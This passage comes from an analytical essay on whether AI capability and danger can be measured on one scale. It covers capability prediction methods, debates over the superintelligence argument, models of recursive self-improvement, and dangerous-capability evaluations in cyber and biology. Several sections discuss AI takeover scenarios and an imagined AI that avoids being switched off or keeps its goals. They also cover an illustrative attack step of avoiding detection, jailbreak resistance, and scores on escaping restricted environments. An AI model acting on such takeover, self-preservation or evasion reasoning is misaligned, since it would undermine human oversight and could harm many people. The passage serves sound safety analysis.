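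The prediction for the Olympiad problem is much too high, since the model scored 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. Multiplying the three chances without taking the root would give 88% and 12%, which happen to be close to the real scores. But this would not work with all 18 scales, because multiplying 18 chances would make even an easy question look hard. Zhou and colleagues also found large errors across their whole collection. The geometric mean separated easier questions from harder ones fairly well, but its probabilities were wrong by about 21 percentage points on average.

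### How accurate the predictions are

For better results, Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each model to learn, from thousands of the model's past answers, which combinations of demands lead to failure. They tested each program on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks they had left out of its training, and finally on whole benchmarks left out in the same way.

The main measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

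| Information used for the prediction | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One difficulty rating for each question | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unusualness, amount of work and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Six selected ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All 18 scales and the guessing rating | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

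The average score is an unfairly weak baseline. It gives every question the same chance of success, so it can't score above 0.5 at separating the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong, though it may still help someone choose between models. A fairer baseline is a single difficulty rating from GPT-4o, which was simply asked how hard each question seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

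The 18 scales do clearly better than that rating on unseen tasks, putting the two questions in the wrong order 19% of the time instead of 30%. The advantage shrinks as the new task becomes less like the old ones, and about half of it disappears on unseen benchmarks, where the error rate is 25%. Many different demands matter, but most of the gain comes from a few of them, since six ratings do almost as well as all 19 on unseen benchmarks.

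The probabilities were accurate, off by an average of about 2 percentage points for unseen tasks and 4 for unseen benchmarks. A second program, a language model trained on the text of the questions, matched ADeLe on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unseen ones and did much worse on unseen benchmarks. It had probably learned features of particular tests that didn't help on others.

Strong reasoning models may be harder to predict. When Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o to rate the questions, the AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Current models are closer to o1 than to GPT-4o in reasoning ability. ADeLe has also so far covered only text questions with answers a program can grade, and the study included no agents working through long tasks. The hospital could use ADeLe to judge whether a model is likely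 to answer a particular medical question correctly, but predictions about a week of unsupervised record-keeping would be less certain.

### Models with several abilities

The four-axis index of 2026 keeps the statistical approach of Epoch's index but gives each model four abilities instead of one. The abilities are named after the benchmarks most closely tied to them. "Fluid intelligence" covers abstract puzzles, "scientific knowledge and reasoning" covers tests such as GPQA, "agentic capabilities" covers long practical tasks, and "legacy QA" covers older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, which determine how much each ability counts towards the expected score.

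In this index, a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to science and agentic skill. A model two points above the benchmark's level in science and two below it in agentic skill would be expected to score 50%, the same as a model at that level in both. The geometric mean from the worked example would give the first model only 32%, because a serious weakness pulls the result down. Which method is right probably depends on the task. Extra knowledge can sometimes replace reasoning in an exam, but a brilliant chemist who can't operate the computer will not finish a computer-based experiment. The index's creators tried a version in which each ability was indispensable, but the calculation did not converge.

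The index was tested by hiding one score at a time and predicting it from the rest. It did far better than a single-scale version, by about 1,000 points on a statistical measure of predictive fit, with an uncertainty of 33. Part of that advantage probably comes from the human test-takers in the data, whose scores fit a single scale especially badly, so the gain may be smaller when comparing only AI models.

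The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available and about six scores for the average test-taker. The creators had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. No recent leading model had taken the older tests that define the fourth ability, so these models' values for that ability came mostly from the assumptions.

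The two methods are therefore suited to different predictions. The four-axis index can estimate a model's missing score on a benchmark that other models have already taken, but it can't predict scores on a new benchmark until some models have taken it. ADeLe can rate a new task from its questions alone, provided someone has already collected many of the model's answers to other questions.

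## Whether the superintelligence argument needs a single scale of intelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until people were far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into a long argument about risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and most critics respond to his version. In outline, it runs as follows:

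1. AI could come to exceed humans greatly in intelligence.
2. Greater intelligence brings greater power.
3. Such a system's goals may conflict with ours.
4. So humans could lose control.

Many critics object that this treats intelligence as a scalar. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what each premise needs.

### What each premise needs

The first premise does not need a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which compares abilities one by one. This comes close to requiring that the intellect be better in every domain, although "virtually" allows a few exceptions. Häggström (2021) defends the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He explicitly calls intelligence multidimensional,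 and says that increasing it means raising at least one dimension without lowering any other, so nobody has to choose how to weight the dimensions.

The second premise assumes less about intelligence. Suppose an AI system is far better than any person at breaking into computers, persuading people and making plans, but cannot draw or recognise a strawberry. We could judge whether it could take control of something important, and whether its weaknesses would get in the way, without deciding how much drawing should count when we compare its overall intelligence with ours. Bostrom lists a handful of abilities that would give an AI system power, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technology research.

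The third premise doesn't rank anything. It requires only that a system could have these abilities and still pursue something harmful.

The argument's premises must refer to the same abilities, however. If AI exceeds humans at mathematics and chess, but power comes from persuasion and hacking, the first two premises can both be true without supporting the conclusion.

### Kelly's and Davis's objections

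The technology writer Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. He says we have no evidence of such an order, and that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He also thinks every mind involves trade-offs, so no single AI will do everything better than we do. Machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

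The animal examples show that some minds can't be ranked in a natural order, but others might be. Trade-offs do constrain a system with fixed resources, but an AI system may have far more computing power and memory than a brain. It could then be worse than a specialised program at every task and still be better than a person at all of them. Kelly's comparison with machines is also less reassuring than he intends, since tanks, aircraft and missiles can't do each other's jobs, but that doesn't make an infantryman facing them any safer.

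In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) makes a narrower objection. He expects Bostrom to call one-dimensional intelligence a simplifying assumption, but he thinks part of the argument depends on it. Bostrom points out that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a human and a mouse, and infers that AI would cover the smaller distance quickly. Davis accepts the comparison but not the inference. Because people like Einstein are so rare, we know less about what made him exceptional than about the thinking that all people share, so the smaller step could take researchers longer.

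The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, published a reply called *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It points out that Bostrom offers his equations for the growth of intelligence only as illustrations, and says he could have represented a system's abilities as a surface in many dimensions. Bostrom also doubts that a single score would be informative. If we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might just have special tricks for IQ questions. This is a good defence of the first premise, but it doesn't answer Davis's doubt about speed, because a system with many separate abilities may still take a long time to improve at the rarest ones.

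### Whether one notion of intelligence can serve every premise

Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" in at least three senses, each of which suits a different part of his argument. When he defines superintelligence, he means ability at nearly every cognitive task that people perform. In his equations, he treats intelligence as a single quantity. When he discusses goals, he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system that could do everything people do would be good at persuasion, but it might not have a single quantity that could grow exponentially. A superb planner might pursue an absurd goal, but it might also be unable to persuade anyone.

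We can repair much of the superintelligence argument by naming specific abilities instead of using the word "intelligence". The argument's claim about goals is harder to repair. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligent system could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept this for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. But they think a system could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

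Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo. The real program knows nothing outside the board, so it threatens nobody. The improved one is supposed to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that can think of these things could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They conclude that no single notion of intelligence is broad enough to make the program dangerous and narrow enough to stop it from reflecting on its goals.

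Häggström replies that the system could reflect on its goals and keep them, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. A paperclip-maximising system considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would pick whichever goal led to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its current one. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the system changed its goal, and promised to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, changing would produce more paperclips. He also notes that greater intelligence makes some beliefs less likely, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent system would come to believe that killing people is wrong only if that were true by a standard it recognised. He leaves partly open whether there is a moral standard independent of anyone's goals.

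His reply works for a system with one definite final goal, but real systems may not have one. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes systems that tend to bring about some result without taking every opportunity to do so. A program might reliably tidy a house by following thousands of simple rules, and never look for new ways to make houses tidier. Such a system would have less reason to protect its goals, though also less reason to take over the world.

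Still, Müller and Cannon would need to show that an intelligent system would revise its goals in our favour, not just that it could revise them. People who have thought deeply about ethics have reached very different conclusions. The third premise is only that a system's goals *may* conflict with ours, which is much weaker than the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

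### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they agree that intelligence has no single scale. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, they also accept that a more intelligent system may meet bottlenecks and not become correspondingly powerful. Their case rests on a comparison with animals, whose intelligence isn't a scalar either. Humans still went to the moon, and there is a clear gap between us and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar gap could open between AI and us.

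The newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in a few specific ways. Even so, they now survive because humans allow it. The example shows that a large difference in power can exist without a single scale of intelligence, and without one side being smarter in every way.

It is less clear which human abilities made the difference. Grace attributes most of human power to shared and accumulated knowledge. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Bob is no cleverer than Alice, so his extra power must come from elsewhere. The contrast between astronauts and chimpanzees therefore combines a difference in brains with an enormous difference in accumulated knowledge.

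Grace goes too far when she says that humans without their culture are much like other animals. Chimpanzees have lived alongside one another for a very long time without building up a comparable culture, most likely because their brains are less suited to language and to learning from others. So intelligence probably did matter, but largely because it let people add to what earlier people knew. AI systems can read much of this accumulated knowledge without producing it. Grace herself guesses that they will be better than people at extracting information from it and at coordinating with one another.

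The other difficulty is that humans are only one case. Davis points out that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without a gain in power like ours. He asks what would follow if AI were to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Grace adds that elephants do not rule gnats. Among animals, greater intelligence has hardly ever led to control over other species, and we can't infer from one exception how large an advantage is necessary, or what kind.

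MIRI answers that AI could differ from us in ways that no two animals differ from each other. Transistors, for example, switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. This may be right, but it is an argument about hardware, and the comparison with chimpanzees adds little to it.

### How intelligence leads to power

A system that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis says running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could do the same work if we waited. MIRI replies that the time saved would make such a system dangerous. A person who went back a thousand years with modern knowledge and technology could become very powerful, and a fast enough group of AI scientists might gain a comparable lead over everyone else in a day.

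Kelly doubts that a lack of thinking usually holds back progress, a belief he calls "thinkism". Nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature. Someone has to run experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. MIRI accepts that waiting for a collider could give people time to monitor an AI. Speed therefore matters most where a system can test its ideas quickly and cheaply, as it often can when looking for flaws in software.

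There must also be room to improve on human performance. Grace observes that no machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, however intelligent it is, and that AI may not be able to predict the weather much further ahead than people can. In contests such as business or war, a small advantage can matter a great deal, although opponents may cancel it out by acquiring similar AI.

She also thinks that people confuse what one person can achieve with what a society can. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of his century, worked on it. We shouldn't expect one system slightly cleverer than a person to do the work of a hundred thousand people. But a developer can run many copies of the same system, so their total work may matter more than the ability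 of each copy. Grace says that systems which together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. The argument doesn't establish which is more likely, or how much of the work would serve the systems' own goals.

Intelligence also seems to give people only modest advantages over one another. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ, and remarks that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. These comparisons would tell us little if people were all very similar in ability, but Grace uses chess to argue that the human range is not especially narrow. The best and worst human players differ by about 2,000 Elo points, while amateur play and random moves differ by perhaps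 400 to 2,800.

But these comparisons involve people who live under the same laws. A clever person can't just take a neighbour's house, and schools and markets spread the benefits of cleverness to other people. The evidence therefore supports Grace's broader point that power depends on money, legal rights, allies and trust as well as intelligence. People could refuse to give AI systems money, rights, allies or trust. For example, if a company sells an AI's work, the company gets the money. People could also use AI tools that act less independently, which would reduce the advantage that more independent systems have over them.

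These protections depend on what people choose to do. An AI system that does a company's accounts may need access to its bank account, and if the owner gives it the password, it doesn't have to earn that access itself. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no reason to think a catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. A perfect scale of intelligence would resolve hardly any of her doubts, because we still wouldn't know how much power each point on it brought.

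### Whether an explosion needs general intelligence

An intelligence explosion would be a period in which AI improved AI, with each improvement making the next larger or faster. The philosopher David Chalmers stated a version of the argument for one that MIRI prefers to Bostrom's because it does not mention intelligence. Chalmers's version says that people may be able to build systems that program better than people do. These systems could build even better programmers, and so on. If other reasoning abilities are correlated with programming ability, they will rise too.

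Chalmers's version claims that skill at building AI can be used to increase that same skill, and that the gains spread to other abilities. The first claim requires the system to be good only at AI research. If an intelligence explosion produced a superhuman programmer with an ordinary grasp of strategy and persuasion, only the first claim would hold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out when the first claim would be true by modeling the process as a set of feedback loops. In this model, acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If making AI 10% better raises research output by 5%, and that extra research makes AI 6% better, the elasticities are 0.5 and 1.2, and their product is 0.6. The first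 10% improvement then leads to further gains of 6%, 3.6%, about 2.2% and so on, which fade after adding up to roughly 25%. If the product were 1.2, the gains would grow from 10% to 12%, then 14.4%, and so on.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, but seem to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them add that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways, which has caused a lot of confusion. Someone who uses the term to mean only that AI helps to build AI is describing something much weaker than an intelligence explosion.

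*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a single number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. In this model, the threshold does not correspond to any particular level of capability, so an explosion can begin before a system matches humans in general ability. Progress could be rapid without compounding, for example because companies were spending more on computers, and compounding could begin before anyone noticed an acceleration. A graph of recent progress is therefore weak evidence of whether improvements are compounding.

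Other models show how much depends on the assumptions. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, where growth accelerates without limit. This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who were estimating how strong the loops are now. But the simulation provides little evidence about how soon software research could be fully automated. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will prevent an explosion even when AI models are central to AI development, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, because adding more agents and computing power also produces more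 waste and repetition.

These calculations bring back part of the measurement problem, because "10% better" has no meaning without a scale that has a true zero. Gregory Lewis argued that measures of AI capability lack one. Researchers can partly avoid this by measuring something concrete, such as how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed score. If new methods halve that amount, the gain is real and can be measured in units of computation. So a model of an intelligence explosion needs a reasonable measure of research productivity, but not of general intelligence.

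The second claim, that gains will spread, has less support. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities because AI systems might become better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving at most economically valuable work. Huan, Li and colleagues found uneven transfer after training models on mathematics, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

However, an AI researcher can build a system that has an ability the researcher lacks. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov. A superhuman programmer that was bad at persuasion could train another system to persuade, if it had suitable data and a way to tell whether the training had worked. Programmers can run a program to see if it works, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy succeeds. So the same loop could produce very rapid progress in some abilities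 and ordinary progress in others.

### Savant systems

The idea of strange intelligence builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI with this mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities a savant system. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), she counts both savant systems and superintelligence as "hyperintelligent", and classes some language models as savant systems. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, she thinks developers would have to make chatbots worse at some tasks to match a normal human's abilities. She warns that people who don't expect superintelligence until AI becomes just like us may be caught off guard.

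Savant systems matter to the argument because its second premise depends only on the abilities that bring power. A system could have enough of those abilities to do great harm and still fail at tasks that a child finds easy. An observer who measured intelligence on a single scale might see those failures, give the system a low overall score and conclude that it was harmless.

An AI system's weaknesses could still limit what it does. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran expects that any system attempting something very big will run into trouble with parts of the job it does very badly. Taking control of a country, for example, would involve many different tasks, and failure at one might ruin the rest. Easwaran notes that systems might learn to avoid what they are bad at, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. He doesn't think their weaknesses remove the risk of extinction,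 but he expects it to look weirder than it does in stories where an AI smoothly solves every problem.

A savant system might also get the skills it lacks from other systems or from people. Schneider's larger concern is that AI systems, their users, cloud platforms and internet-connected devices will form networks that behave like agents, and she asks how anyone could control them. In such a network, one system might find a flaw in a bank's software while another wrote a convincing message to an employee. A person could also plan an attack that the system could carry out but would never have organised alone.

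## Whether the capacity for catastrophe is a single quantity

A catastrophe usually takes several steps, and a failure at any one of them can prevent it. Yet people rank AI systems by how dangerous they are, much as they rank them by intelligence. A newspaper may call the latest model the most dangerous yet, and a law may set extra duties for every model above some threshold. Both treat the capacity for catastrophe, the ability to cause or help cause harm on a very large scale, as a single quantity.

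### An attack with four steps

Suppose an attack on a power company has four steps. The attacker has to get into the network, find the computers that matter, take control of them, and avoid detection until the damage is done. The table gives the chances that two imaginary systems, D and E, succeed at each step.

| System | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average | Whole attack, alone | Whole attack, with an expert at step 4 |
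|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, D's chance of completing the attack is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. E has the same average, but it never completes the attack because it can't do the last step.

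If a human expert who is certain to succeed at the fourth step works with E, the overall probability of success rises from 0 to 0.8. The same expert would raise D's probability only from 0.24 to 0.34. D is therefore more dangerous than E when neither has help, but much less dangerous when each works with this expert. E is a small example of a savant system, and its weakness protects the power company only while nobody makes up for it. Software that could do the fourth step would help E just as much as the expert does.

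Defences also change the result. If the company installs a check that stops nine out of ten attempts at the first step, the probability for E and the expert falls from 0.8 to 0.08.

A single number can sensibly express how likely a particular system is to complete a particular attack, given who is using it, with what tools and against what defences. It is a mistake to assign that number to the system alone. Combining different hazards into one score would also require weights for how bad each would be and how often people would attempt it, which no test of the system can supply. Some systems can still be compared, because a system that is at least as good as another at every step of an attack is at least as likely to complete it with the same help and against the same defences.

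### When the steps are not independent

Steps in a real attack are rarely independent. Suppose D succeeds at all four steps against the 70% of companies that run old software and fails at all four against the rest. Its chance at each step is still 0.7, but its chance of completing the attack is now 0.7 instead of 0.24. Dependence can also lower that chance. D fails at each step against 30% of companies, and because four times 30% is more than 100%, the failures could be spread so that every company stops D at some step. D would then never complete an attack. Four scores of 0.7 are therefore compatible with any probability of completing the attack from 0 to 0.7. E's probability is 0 however the steps are related, because there is a step it can never do.

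To calculate the chance that a system completes every step, a tester needs the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If D gets into 70% of networks and then has a 90% chance at each of the three later steps, its chance of completing all four is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.51. Testing each skill separately can't provide these conditional chances.

The chance of success also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If D could try each step twice, and the second try were independent of the first, its chance at each step would rise to 0.91 and its chance of completing the attack to 0.69. An attacker searching for flaws in a copy of the software can try thousands of times without anyone noticing, but one who triggers an alarm inside a company's network may get only one attempt.

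### How developers divide the hazard

Some developers assess hazards separately instead of publishing one danger score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity and the lower High level in biology and chemistry. It does not reach High in AI self-improvement, which covers skills such as debugging experiments and training other models.

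The thresholds describe different abilities. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices trying to create known severe threats. It reaches Critical in that category if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process on its own.

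Several of these definitions include a user. High capability in biology describes what a novice can do with the model's help, and the same model might add almost nothing to what a specialist can already do. The levels also don't share a common scale, so we can't conclude from "Critical" and "High" that Astra would cause more harm through cyberattacks than through biology.

The evidence for the levels varies in strength. In a test supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor,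 GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

In biology, Astra passed OpenAI's provisional mark on three of the four tests for the High level. One of those passes depends on counting refusals as correct answers, which OpenAI does to avoid underestimating the model. Astra answered 63% of the questions on that test correctly, below the mark of 80%, but its score rises to 90% when refusals are included. OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution that further laboratory studies might overturn. It also warns that all its tests give a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better software or further training might bring out abilities that the testers missed.

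Anthropic similarly divides chemical and biological risk. It treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1, the level for existing weapons, but not CB-2, the level for new ones. It also judged that Opus 5 had not crossed its separate threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same CB-1 rating and the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

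### Whether hazardous knowledge follows general capability

If all dangerous abilities rose in step with general capability, one measurement would be enough and separate thresholds would be unnecessary. The best-known evidence that they do is from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. The researchers were mainly concerned that developers could present ordinary capability improvements as safety progress. To check which safety tests allowed this, they gave each model a general capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety test.

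One of the tests was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone plan an attack. The table gives the rank correlations for the 26 chat models. Of these, 21 had estimates of training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
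| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues report these figures as negative, because they scored the test so that more hazardous knowledge meant a worse result.

The correlations are high, but probably no higher than they would be for an ordinary exam. The average correlation between the 12 capability benchmarks was 0.675. If every pair correlated at that level, each benchmark would correlate at about 0.84 with the first principal component of the set. Scores on questions about dangerous biology seem to have followed much the same pattern as scores on questions about medicine or law. Part of the correlation probably comes from the large differences in size between the models, as it does with other benchmarks.

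A model's ability to cause harm also depends on whether a user can get it to help, not just on whether it knows the answers to such questions. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. More capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting them, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. By the researchers' own standard, correlations that low mean that resistance is mostly separate from general capability. Two models with equal knowledge could therefore differ greatly in what they would give an attacker.

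Comparisons between more recent, more closely matched models show that one dangerous ability can advance much more than another. Astra, the most capable model OpenAI has broadly released, was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at cyberattacks. On a test of escaping from restricted software environments, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one. Their results were much closer on OpenAI's new tests of biological design, which are meant to show whether a model is approaching the Critical level. Astra scored 0.528 to Sol's 0.529 on one test, 0.42 to 0.43 on another, and 0.40 to 0.30 on a third. Someone who measured only the advance in cybersecurity would have expected a much larger advance in biology.

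A developer can also hold back particular abilities. On many tests, Opus 5 is about as good as Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In *Claude Opus 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi observes that Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, and attributes this partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid the relevant training. Anthropic says that the later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reports. If thezvi's explanation is right, the correlation between general and dangerous capability depends partly on what developers choose to train, and it could weaken if more of them avoided such training.

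General capability is a reasonable guide to which models know more about dangerous subjects when the models differ greatly in size, but a much poorer guide to how two recent models compare on a particular hazard.

### The gap between open and closed models in cyberattacks

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can do this for a copy running on a stranger's computer, and the person running it can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The same abilities are therefore more dangerous in an open-weight model. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which is roughly how much time defenders have to prepare.

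AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

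The lag is longer on the long attack, as we would expect if small weaknesses add up over many steps. To complete 32 independent steps half the time, a system would need a 98% chance of success at each one. But GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like one obstacle than a series of small slips. AISI says its results can't show whether the model lacked a skill it needed for that step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. It also considers the long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them.

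A month later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. On the same 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

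Another of their tests shows how partial scores can mislead. Models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks, and they received credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but it did not achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code the attacker likes, for any of the flaws. The leading models achieved it for 20 on average.

These figures come from undefended networks. The simulation had no security staff, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its designers had left open on purpose. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, so their conclusion depends on the target as well as the model. AISI also warns against inferring other capabilities from its cyber results. An open-weight model that is five months behind at cyberattacks might be two years behind at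 biology, or not behind at all.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A hazard that needs laboratory work adds another difficulty, because a language model can give instructions but a person has to carry them out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much the instructions help. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together represented the production of a virus. Half could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

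The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

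This help barely showed in the main result because growing cells was only one step in the sequence. Everyone who finished the sequence had grown cells. Of the 53 people with models who grew cells, four finished, compared with five of the 42 without models. The later tasks, especially assembling DNA, stopped most people. For that task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Raising the success rate at growing cells from 55% to 69%, with the same chances of completing the later tasks, would have added only about one person to the number who finished.

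The trial also shows how steps can depend on one another. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce virus particles, and the researchers released the tasks at different times. The success rates for separate tasks therefore partly reflect who had qualified to try them and how much time was left. Multiplying these rates would not give a reliable success rate for the whole sequence.

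The result is weak evidence that language models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with language models making completion a quarter as likely or 2.6 times as likely. The models were also from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. But the tasks were easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

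The trial does count against inferring what a novice can do with a model from the model's exam results. The researchers chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, some of which were above those of human experts. But experts write the questions in such benchmarks, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. In the four-step example, improving the written advice raises the chance of success at some steps, but the novice may lack the manual skill needed for another.

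### Training compute as a legal threshold

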